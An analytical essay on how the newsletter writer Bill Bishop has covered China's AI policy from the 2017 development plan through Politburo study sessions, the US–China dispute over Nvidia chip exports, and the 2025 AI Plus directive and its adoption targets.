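# Bill Bishop on China's AI plans, from the 2017 development plan to AI Plus

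## Bishop's newsletters and the 2017 AI plan

Bill Bishop is an American writer and former media executive who publishes Sinocism, a subscription newsletter about Chinese politics, business and foreign policy. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a national AI strategy with goals out to 2030. Bishop covered it within days and has followed Beijing's AI plans since, including the AI Plus initiative of August 2025 and its follow-up in 2026. He works mostly from official plans, directives, and the summaries that state media publish after closed meetings. State media often give English readers much less of this material than Chinese readers get, as the translation project DigiChina pointed out in *Translation* (2018), so what English readers learn depends a good deal on who reads the Chinese texts for them.

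### Bishop and his readers

Bishop co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch in the late 1990s and lived in Beijing from 2005 to 2015, after two shorter stays, according to the Lowy Institute's *Bill Bishop*. He started Sinocism there as a blog and switched to email in 2012 because of China's internet filters (Turvill, 2021, *The original Substacker*). In October 2017 he became the first writer on the newsletter platform Substack and began to charge. He had about 30,000 subscribers by then, whom Substack described as largely diplomats, policy makers, financial professionals, journalists and academics. In *Get smarter about China*, Bishop now says his newsletters have nearly 400,000 readers. Most of them probably don't pay, since in 2021, when he had about 90,000 subscribers, the paying share was a single-digit percentage.

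Bishop (2017) announced in early November 2017 that the free weekly edition was moving to the news site Axios, and the first issue of Axios China (2017) went out on 10 November. Axios China had more than 50,000 subscribers by its 29 June 2018 edition. The latest edition on his author page, Axios' *Bill Bishop of Sinocism*, is dated 10 May 2019, so he seems to have written it for about eighteen months. Many Sinocism issues since October 2017 are not free, and the public can read only their headlines and a few opening paragraphs.

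Sinocism's *Congress Work Report Roadmap* (27 July 2017) is a good example of how Bishop works. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had just addressed provincial and ministerial officials ahead of that autumn's Communist Party congress. Bishop linked to the English reports from Xinhua, the state news agency, and picked out Xi's line about the nation moving from standing up to becoming better off to getting stronger. He put the Chinese wording next to it, which lets readers recognise the slogan later. Then he pasted in two paragraphs of the fuller Chinese text and added one sentence of his own, telling readers to expect this to be a very good guide to Xi's report at the congress and a reminder that Marxism "does actually still matter to the CCP". In that summer's issues, his opinions often follow the word "Comment", so they are usually easy to tell from the official text.

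This kind of reading is good evidence of what the leadership wants. It is much weaker evidence of whether the leadership will get it.

### What force the documents have

A State Council plan is an instruction to officials, not a statute. The covering notice to China's State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is addressed to every provincial government and ministry, with the request to "please carefully implement" what follows. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) classes the plan as government policy, valid nationwide. Officials therefore have to act on it, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. A State Council opinion, the form the cabinet chose for AI Plus in 2025, works in much the same way. It sets direction and tasks, and ministries and provinces write the detailed measures.

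Local governments carry out most of the plan, as Gregory Allen stressed in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials and executives. The plan attaches no penalties but can still lead to heavy spending. At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion, to AI.

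The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, holds study sessions at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then speaks. Xinhua publishes a summary, known as a readout. Xi's words carry more political authority than a cabinet document, but a readout normally has no budget or deadline. Officials use it to work out which existing priorities to push harder.

The Government Work Report and the Five-Year Plan set the government's schedule. The premier delivers the work report to the national legislature each March, with targets and tasks for the year. (Bishop's July 2017 example refers to a different report, the Party's own, which its leader gives every five years.) For a Five-Year Plan, the Party's Central Committee makes proposals, the State Council drafts the text and the legislature approves it. Some of the plan's numerical targets are binding, and ministries have to fit their own plans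 around it. An AI goal that moves from a readout into one of these documents has become part of the government's regular work.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated the whole text into English within two weeks (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan has three steps, each with a technical goal and two output targets, one for the "core" AI industry and one for "related" industries.

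| By | Ambition | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level; AI the main driver of industrial upgrading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications all at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

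A trillion renminbi was then worth almost $150 billion. The core targets imply fast but steady growth of roughly 22% a year between 2020 and 2025 and 20% a year after that. The related-industry targets are odder, with a fivefold rise in the first five years, or about 38% a year, and then only a doubling in the next five. These totals depend heavily on which firms the statisticians count as "related", so they are a poor test of whether the plan worked.

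The 2017 plan said China led the world in voice and visual recognition and ranked second in papers and patents. It also acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, software and much else, and had far too few top researchers. It proposed using AI in areas including healthcare, pensions, the courts and national defence. In a passage on political control, it said AI would help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so maintain social stability.

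The plan gives overall coordination to a Party-state committee on science and technology reform, one of the small groups through which Xi exercises power. It assigns the daily work to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is to house a new AI Plan Implementation Office. The plan also provides for an expert advisory committee and annual assessments. Under a principle translated as "Market-Dominant", companies choose the technical routes, while the government supplies planning, policy support, regulation and ethical rules.

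### From panopticon to superpower

Bishop was away when the plan came out, having told readers on 19 July that he was driving to Maine (Sinocism's *US-China Dialogue Underwhelms?*, 2017). He covered the plan on Monday 24 July, as the sixth of eight lead items in Sinocism's *Building A Leninist Panopticon* (2017). The heading was "Artificial Intelligence Plus Limited Civil Liberties = Leninist Panopticon?", a panopticon being a prison where a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Under it he put a New York Times report on the plan, the State Council's notice in Chinese, and three pieces on surveillance, which covered police use of big data, crime prediction, and software to rate Communist Party members. He added no comment, so the only sign of his own judgement is the heading, which he phrased as a question. The plan's passage on social stability supports the heading, but it is a small part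 of a document mostly about research and industry.

By December he was writing about rivalry instead. The Axios China edition of 8 December 2017 opened with a short item on AI and a link to what Bishop called "my full story", Axios' *The next big U.S.-China competition* (2017), which is only a few hundred words long.

It opens with China in an AI "frenzy", spurred in part by the July plan, which Bishop describes as promising huge policy and financial support for expansive goals up to 2030. He asks whether AI will sharpen competition between the US and China, and answers: "Right now, the most likely outcome is that it will." For evidence he turns to a white paper by Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group. They argued that the two countries already formed a global AI duopoly, because China had several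 structural advantages:

- huge data sets from nearly a billion internet users, with few privacy restrictions
- a fast-growing pool of AI engineers
- some of the world's best and most aggressive entrepreneurs
- a very supportive government, with money to spend

Bishop sees the plan as part of a larger blueprint for China to become a superpower and bring about "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", with the Communist Party still in control. Rejuvenation, the official name for restoring China's greatness, appears in the plan as an ultimate aim, but the superpower blueprint is Bishop's interpretation. He supports it by quoting Elsa Kania, a CNAS fellow, on China's wish to "occupy the commanding heights" of AI, strengthen state security and defence, and build systems that monitor and give early warning of threats. He concludes that China has the data, talent, money, regulatory environment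 and government vision to become an AI superpower, and that competition with the US is far more likely than cooperation, "as in an increasing number of other areas".

That last phrase matters, I would say, more than the duopoly argument does.

In July, in the Sinocism issue that previewed the Party congress, he had already called the problems between the two countries structural, with no easy way to change the downward trajectory. He expected more rivalry in almost every area, and AI was one example. The forecast has held up, but he gave no date or measure for it, and someone who knew nothing about AI could have made it from the state of the relationship alone.

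The duopoly conclusion has held up better than the reasons Bishop gave for it. Lee was a venture capitalist with a stake in the Chinese tech boom. When Eurasia Group announced its paper with Lee, it promised detail on where China's AI sector lagged as well as where it was leaping ahead, but Bishop lists only the advantages. Much of the case rests on China having more data. GZERO Media (2017) reported that China had three times as many mobile phone users as the US, ten times the online food orders and fifty times the mobile payments. Allen's CNAS report gives two reasons to doubt the argument from data. Training data mostly serve one application, so health records don't help a driverless car, and computing power is often the limit in cutting-edge research. On talent, Allen cites a Tsinghua University count of 18,232 AI specialists in China against 28,536 in the US, but only 977 against 5,518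 in the top tier. The same study nonetheless described a race of "two giants", and Allen agreed, with caveats, that China had reached the front rank by mid-2018.

Kania's quotations come from Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a brief that the plan's translators published that August. She wrote one of its three parts. Her co-authors were much more sceptical, but the Axios article included none of their scepticism. Rogier Creemers, a Leiden scholar of Chinese technology policy, compared the plan to a "Santa's list" that gave little insight into how to achieve anything on it except by spending. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He expected real resources to follow, but called it an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, since the leadership was focused on domestic problems such as the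 cost of healthcare in an ageing country.

Triolo, who wrote the duopoly paper with Lee, made a different point with Graham Webster of Yale. They saw the influence of a waning Ministry of Science and Technology that wanted to stay relevant. They doubted that its planners would do much to lead AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. China would probably be among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, they wrote, "though it may not be a government plan that makes the difference".

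Bishop and the DigiChina group largely agree on what the plan says but draw different conclusions from it. Bishop reads it as a statement of national purpose, and the text supports him, because the drafters wrote about international competition and security in the opening pages. But his article doesn't address the gap between stating a purpose and achieving it, and the drafters' own list of weaknesses would have been the obvious place to start.

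### Made in China 2025 and the 2018 study session

Chips were on that list, and over the next year they became the central issue. Made in China 2025, an industrial policy from May 2015, already aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology across many industries and to raise domestic semiconductor production to 80% of domestic consumption by 2030. Allen treats this policy and the 2017 plan together as the core of China's AI strategy. In 2018, US export restrictions nearly bankrupted ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that relied on American chips. That November, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China had to learn from the "disaster" and build chips and basic software that it controlled.

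The headline of Bishop's 23 October issue, *Xi again stresses self-reliance* (Bishop, 2018), shows that he was tracking the shift. On 31 October Xinhua reported that Xi had led a Politburo study session on AI. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, it was the only such session until April 2025. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, so at least that committee existed by then. Xi told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies and keep them "firmly grasped in our own hands", in the translation Allen uses.

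The same day, Bishop (2018) wrote in *Politburo signals more support for economy* that Xi had made clear his goal of seizing the commanding heights of AI with self-reliant core technologies. In his view, the Party clearly sees AI as the main technology battleground of the future, with massive economic, social and military advantages for the winner. He joked that Xi wants a "Red Era" of AI, not a "Golden Era". Xi did call for self-reliance in his remarks, but the battleground claim is Bishop's inference, a reasonable one given the plan's language about international competition. Xinhua's headline was milder, emphasizing the "healthy development" of AI. The rest of the issue is behind a paywall, and the public part doesn't show which passages Bishop translated or whether he discussed the risks of AI.

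The 2 November 2018 edition of Bishop's free newsletter, Axios China, covers that week's Politburo meeting on the economy but not the one on AI. In it, Bishop predicted that Xi would treat any trade deal with Washington as a delaying tactic while China reduced its reliance on the US. Allen came to much the same view from his own meetings, where he found leaders who wanted to keep access to foreign technology for now and do without it later. That shift has proved slow. In January 2026, *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) still listed advanced chips and the tools to make them among the industry's structural constraints.

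## The April 2025 Politburo session and the case for a separate Chinese AI stack

The ZTE affair of 2018 threatened one Chinese company, but in October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in these chips, responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, that stayed within the limits. *Back to the Future*, a note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, argues that the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

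In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released an AI model good enough, and apparently cheap enough, to frighten American investors. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value on 27 January (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

Bishop wrote about it the same day in *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call* (2025). He thought the market reaction looked overblown. In his view, DeepSeek's engineers had made some very good innovations, but the firm had spent far more than the roughly $6 million some people were quoting. Its leaders also kept calling the supply of advanced chips a bottleneck, and he cited a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had told China's premier this a week earlier. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the US banned the H20 next, which it did in April. He also expected a wider split over AI between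 America's close friends and everyone else, especially the Global South.

So three months before the Politburo met, Bishop already took it that China had excellent engineers and too few good chips.

### What Xi told the Politburo

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and Xi spoke after him. The next day's issue of Sinocism, *April Politburo Study Session on AI is bad news for Nvidia*, opens with a few highlights and Bishop's comments, then gives the full readout in English and Chinese.

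Bishop's translation agrees on the main points with *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bishop also includes Xi's admission that China still has shortcomings in fundamental theory and core technologies, a sentence that appears in the Chinese text he printed but not in CSET's translation.

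Bishop based his headline on the passage about chips. Xi wants China to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software and to build an "independent, controllable, and collaboratively functioning AI foundational hardware and software system". Bishop took this as more bad news for Nvidia and more good news for Huawei, a Chinese company that makes rival AI chips. In later issues, he describes Xi's aim as a Chinese AI stack, meaning every layer of AI technology, from chips and basic software to models and applications.

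The readout names neither company, sets no deadline, and includes no instruction to stop buying foreign chips. But the meaning of "independent" is fairly clear. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, explains the Chinese term as freedom from troublesome foreign dependencies, and it is hard to see how a system built on Nvidia could qualify. Bishop's account of Xi's goal is sound, but the readout gives little indication of how soon Xi wants to reach it.

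The goal wasn't new either, since Xi had said much the same about core technologies in 2018. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's forum on the session, was mainly struck by how consistent the readout was with the Party's earlier messages. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that study sessions usually broadcast a view the leader already holds. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from this that DeepSeek's success had not led Xi to change strategy. Paul Triolo, who in 2017 had doubted that government planners would do much to lead Chinese AI, now came close to Bishop's view, reading the chip passage as a direct response to US policy and to the fear of falling behind.

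Bishop then says that Xi wants AI to diffuse through the economy and society "much faster". The paragraph he quotes is about combining AI with industry, upgrading traditional sectors and sharing data, so the point about speed is his own interpretation. Other readers also saw an emphasis on diffusion. ChinaTalk noted that the call for an "application-oriented" approach had moved up into the headline, and interpreted it as a call to spread existing technology. Loke thought China expected to compete with the US more through adoption than through a race to artificial general intelligence. Four months later, the AI Plus directive set targets for adoption.

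In the last paragraph of the readout, Xi calls AI an international public good and promises help to countries in the Global South. Bishop thought this read like "a smart response" to the draft AI Diffusion rule, an American plan to sort the world's countries into three tiers and ration computing power between them. (The rule's name is confusing, because it concerned who could get chips, not how widely people use AI.)

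That is plausible, and Triolo also saw the rule as part of what Xi was reacting to. But Xi doesn't mention it, and his words have other possible sources. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced the "public good" phrase to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. ChinaTalk's author thought Xi had changed the phrase's meaning from preventing shared dangers to spreading the benefits of AI, and cynically paraphrased it as "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal". Such an offer competes with Washington's three tiers whether or not the drafters had them in mind.

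Bishop concluded that the two countries "have reached the point of no return in building bifurcated AI systems", however far the US might pull back on export controls. He was predicting that China would keep developing its own chips even if the US stopped withholding them. This is a stronger claim than saying China wanted its own chips because of the US restrictions, which many people would have accepted. One readout can't establish Bishop's prediction, particularly one from a month when Washington had just tightened the controls.

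### The paragraph on risk

Bishop translated Xi's paragraph on the dangers of AI but did not comment on it. In it, Xi calls the risks unprecedented and asks for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

Several specialists considered this the most newsworthy part. Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation soon. ChinaTalk found the wording similar to that of documents China's new AI safety association had circulated at a summit in Paris, which proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also said that a July 2024 promise of AI safety oversight had yet to produce much, and that actions would show whether the leadership was serious.

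Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, were more cautious than Singer. They agreed that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" dated from 2018, earlier Chinese guidelines already referred to similar emergency mechanisms, and Xi named no particular risk. They thought the speech gave more emphasis to China's existing position without changing its direction, which seems to me the best supported view.

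The omission doesn't damage Bishop's argument about chips, but a subscriber who read only his highlights would have thought the document was entirely about competition. "Controllable" occurs twice in the readout, once for hardware and software free of foreign control and once for AI that people can keep under control, and Bishop wrote only about the first meaning.

### Why Bishop thinks China won't stay "addicted"

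On 28 May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on CNBC that the company needed to be in China because half of the world's AI researchers are there. He argued that the platform with the most developers wins, as Windows and the iPhone did, and that if developers in China build on American technology, AI will run best on that technology all over the world.

Bishop replied in Sinocism the next day that "Huang is not wrong", but that Huang's goal was at odds with Xi's. Bishop accepted that Chinese companies, government bodies and the military would happily buy Nvidia chips in the near term, because they were still better than domestic ones. But he took Xi's "independent, controllable" system to mean "a de-Nvidia'd Chinese technology stack", and thought China was "probably a lost cause" for the company. Huang's argument also gives Beijing a reason to resist, because if developers do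 get locked in to a platform, a government that fears dependence should want to leave it early.

The Trump administration soon adopted a blunter version of Huang's argument. In July it reversed its H20 ban, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to let China have just enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting.

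Bishop answered in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (2025), dated 28 August, just after Nvidia had reported no H20 sales to China in its second quarter. He argued that Lutnick had only strengthened the people who already wanted Nvidia out, including the security agencies, parts of the bureaucracy, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Many Chinese firms wanted the best technology and didn't want to rely on Huawei, he acknowledged, but "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences." As precedents, he pointed out that regulators had gone after Alibaba and the government had destroyed the education companies' industry, both against the companies' wishes.

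He called the addiction theory another variant of the "China Fantasy", an old label for the belief that trade would make China politically liberal. In both cases Americans count on commerce to override the Party's plans. Rhodium Group also judged that keeping China hooked on American technology did not fit Beijing's push for self-reliance.

Bishop's precedents are good evidence that the Party can overrule companies such as Alibaba, but they are a weaker guide to what it will do about chips. The Party could break up the tutoring business without giving up anything it badly wanted, whereas a shortage of chips slows the AI development that Xi is asking for. The more important conflict may be between two of the Party's own goals, fast progress in AI and independence from America, and the precedents don't show which comes first. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*,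 on China's debate over a later Nvidia chip, takes its title from this choice.

In September the pressure on companies became an order. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told firms to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Regulators had asked Huawei, Alibaba and others how their chips compared with Nvidia's, and concluded that Chinese products matched or beat anything US rules let Nvidia sell there. In *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (2025), Bishop asked why Chinese authorities would then want firms to buy from an American company. The question is fair but applies only to weakened chips, as Bishop recognized. He wrote that it wasn't clear whether policymakers wanted firms to avoid all Nvidia chips or only the "hobbled ones".

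### What would prove Bishop wrong

Bishop had already set a test of his view in the 28 August issue. Nvidia wanted permission to sell China a modified version of Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. If Washington approved it and Chinese firms bought it in bulk, Bishop wrote, the resistance to the H20 had been a ploy to get the better chip and "my take is wrong". If Chinese officials still discouraged firms from buying, he thought it would be hard to see how Nvidia's sales in China could recover. By 17 September he was calling this a "binary situation" for Nvidia, though he still saw some chance of a ploy, perhaps to get the full Blackwell and looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

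Bishop deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind, which few commentators do. But only Washington could start the test, and he puts no number on "in bulk". The two outcomes could also overlap, because a government could buy Blackwells for several years while it builds up its own industry. That is roughly the plan Gregory Allen heard about from Chinese officials in 2018. Large purchases would therefore be stronger evidence against Bishop's timing than against the direction he predicts.

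In its newsletter that September, CSET said Beijing's motives "remain unclear" and gave the same two possible explanations. Cancelling the orders could show confidence in domestic chipmakers, or it could be "a shrewd tactical move" to get better American chips.

Bishop then moved toward that position himself. He published *Xi-Trump meeting; US to sell Nvidia B30A chips to China?* (2025) on 29 October, hours before the two presidents met in South Korea. In it he cited an estimate that the B30A, the modified Blackwell, would be more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. The estimate came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed the sale. He added that Huawei didn't expect a chip in that class before the end of 2028 at best. He said neither he nor anyone he had spoken to knew whether Beijing was bluffing, but if he had to bet, he would put the odds of a ploy "slightly higher"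 than those of a full closure of the market.

In May Bishop had called China probably a lost cause, so this is a big shift. Quoting only the spring and summer issues will make him sound more certain than he was.

### H200s instead of Blackwells

Trump and Xi talked about chips but not about Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reported that two people familiar with the Chinese market doubted Beijing would soon change its stance on Nvidia, though one thought the Chinese side would still consider the B30A if Washington approved it.

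On 8 December Trump approved a different chip, the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Nvidia's top products stayed off limits, but the H200 was still at least a generation ahead of China's best chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025).

Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were discussing only limited access to the chips. Bishop's 11 December issue has H200s in its title, but that item is behind the paywall. The next day, in *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks* (2025), Bishop discussed the White House's plan to put the chips through a "security inspection" in the US before sending them to China. He thought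 the inspection was probably a way around the law against export taxes. He wrote that it might also convince the more paranoid parts of the Chinese system that Americans were inserting backdoors, and that China might end up buying fewer chips than Nvidia hoped.

China did buy few H200s for a long time. Nusca's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) covered a January 2026 report that China had told tech firms to pause their orders for the chip. By early March, Nvidia had reportedly moved factory capacity from the H200 to its next generation, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026). Two weeks later, Huang said he had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Yet on 14 July the US official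 in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

In August, China began to allow H200 imports case by case, with ByteDance and Tencent among the first recipients. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

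Nobody ran Bishop's test as he stated it, because Washington had still not approved a modified Blackwell by then. The H200 provides a partial test. If the resistance to the H20 had been only a ploy to get a better chip, Chinese firms should have bought H200s quickly, but hardly any arrived for about eight months. That favours Bishop's original view over his October bet and supports his April prediction that China would keep going even if the US relented.

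The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips all along. US licences also limited the numbers, and in February they covered only "small amounts". Sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter were still substantial, given that Nvidia had said in August 2025 it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if the political problems went away. But Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2025, growing by half each year, which would imply nearly $19 billion a quarter in 2026, about eight times actual sales.

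Bishop's two outcomes did not allow for a partial opening of this kind. Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese financial news service, had reported that government-led computing centres and state telecom operators had largely replaced Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, while private cloud companies still preferred Nvidia. That split fits a partial opening better than it fits either of Bishop's outcomes.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. In his October issue Bishop complained about a "crazy loophole" that let Chinese users rent the most advanced US chips through overseas cloud services. This made it much easier for Beijing to turn away imports, so the refusals are weaker evidence of confidence in domestic chips than they seem. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs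 of training on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. On that evidence the two countries' AI systems were still far from separate in late 2026, whatever Xi had decided. New US rules of 16 November bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. If the rules work, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on domestic chips, and US policy will have caused much of the split that Bishop expected Beijing to cause.

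## AI Plus and its follow-up, 2024 to 2026

While Washington and Beijing argued about chips, the Chinese government was preparing a programme on using AI. Its name, AI Plus, means AI plus a sector, such as manufacturing or healthcare. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment specialist on Chinese AI policy, writes in his essay *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the name copies that of the 2015 Internet Plus campaign.

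The phrase "AI Plus" is older than the national policy. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) traces it to at least 2016. Chinese media were writing about "AI+Education" within weeks of the 2017 plan, and Shanghai opened a pilot zone in 2019 for AI plus manufacturing, transport and daily life. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* dates the national launch to the Government Work Report of March 2024, while *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates it to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, an annual meeting at which leaders set economic priorities. March 2024 is the better date because the work report already used the slogan.

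On 26 February 2025, Bishop (2025) described a visit by the premier, Li Qiang, to China's three big state telecom companies in *AI; Chips; Taiwan; PLAN down under; Capital outflows*. Li told them to "deeply promote 'AI+'", a week before he was due to deliver that year's work report. State television had also just led its evening news with AI, promising industry projects in 18 "core directions" and pilot zones in 11 places. Bishop called this "AI fever" and thought Li's visit might be a foretaste of the coming legislative session. He was right, as AI Plus appeared again in the March report, though this was fairly predictable for a slogan from the year before.

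### The directive of August 2025

The State Council finished its directive on AI Plus on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. Sheehan says the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wrote it. He ranks it below the 2017 plan and the 2023 rules on generative AI, but above most other Chinese AI policies.

Bishop gave his readers a full translation the next day. There are now two English versions, Sinocism's translation of the State Council (2025) text and CSET's, published as the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The directive covers six areas:

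- science and technology, including AI models for research and shared scientific datasets
- industry, from product design and factory work to crop breeding and farm drones
- consumption, especially AI phones, cars, robots and home devices
- people's livelihoods, including teaching, assisted diagnosis, elder care and training for workers
- governance, including city management, government paperwork, public security and control of online information
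- global cooperation, with open-source technology, help for the Global South and a central role for the United Nations

The State Council wants "broad and deep integration" of AI with these areas by 2027. It wants the "intelligent economy" to be an important source of growth by 2030, and China to have "fully" entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035. The only numerical targets for these dates are penetration rates of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

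Eight supporting measures follow, on models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open source, talent, funding and law, and security. The State Council encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work and wants publicly funded copyrighted material opened up lawfully. It also asks for protection against opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination.

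Sheehan highlighted the directive's sentence about limiting AI's effect on jobs. He had not seen a higher-level Chinese document deal directly with unemployment caused by AI, and he had heard that the NDRC was increasingly worried about it. He and Trivium both noticed that the directive doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Trivium thought Beijing was in a hurry mainly because China's workforce is shrinking and has to become more productive if the economy is to keep growing.

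### What the 70% and 90% targets count

Sinocism translates the 2027 target as a "penetration rate of applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and intelligent agents" above 70%. Terminals are devices such as phones, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. CSET's translation omits "applications such as", so the list looks complete, although the Chinese leaves it open. CSET also translates the same Chinese term as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so someone reading only CSET's version could think the government had changed its measure.

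Neither phrase specifies how to calculate the percentage. Under consumption, the State Council lists cars, phones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables as new-generation terminals. People replacing their old phones could take China most of the way to 70% if officials count everyone who owns at least one of these, but the target is much harder if they count companies that use agents in their daily work.

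Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with legal or policy backgrounds, whether the rates refer to the six areas or to the whole economy. He got different answers, and most added that the text is unclear. He considers the targets "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible" and more symbolic than a real measure. That seems right under stricter definitions of the rates, but less so if owning a phone counts.

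According to Singer's headline, China will integrate AI into 90% of its economy by 2030, though his article refers more loosely to "90 percent of wide swaths" of it. A share of the economy would normally mean a share of output or of industries, which is different from a penetration rate, a count of users, devices or organisations. Nearly everyone in a country could carry an AI phone while its factories hardly used AI. Singer's case against the plan doesn't depend on the figure, but the headline makes Beijing's promise sound clearer and larger than it is. Trivium says it knows of no Chinese policy with a target for how much AI should add to growth.

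### Bishop looks at the supply side

Bishop (2025) mentions AI Plus in the headline of the 27 August issue, *SCO Summit; PRC trade negotiator invites himself to DC*, but the public text ends before that item. His only public comments on the directive that week are in the next day's issue, where he calls it "ambitious" and says it is worth revisiting.

He then reprinted three of the eight supporting measures, on models, computing power and open source. He thought they fitted with a Financial Times report that China was about to increase production of 7-nanometre chips, which are far behind Nvidia's best. He wondered whether the chips would be good enough to give policymakers the confidence to squeeze Nvidia out.

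The connection is reasonable because the measure on computing power includes support for Chinese AI chips and the software that runs on them. Trivium considered the software support especially important, because Nvidia's programming tools may protect its position more than its hardware does, and Huawei's alternative lags well behind. Trivium also saw the call for more efficient training methods as a way around US chip controls.

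Bishop picked the part of the directive closest to his existing argument about Nvidia. Sheehan thought the supporting measures mostly repeated older policies, and that the new push was to get AI into use. Bishop wrote almost nothing about that push in his public text.

### Can the plan spread AI through the economy?

Sheehan calls plans of this kind "call and response". The central government announces a priority, and local officials, who expect promotion for acting on it, set up funds, pilot projects and research centres. Private investors then invest too, hoping for subsidies and profits. A lot of the money is wasted, but Sheehan watched the 2015 and 2017 plans firsthand and believes they sped up the internet and AI industries.

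Money was plentiful in those years, but Sheehan cites Rhodium Group figures showing government revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. He also thinks that years of erratic regulation broke investors' trust, and that fitting AI into a factory is far harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app.

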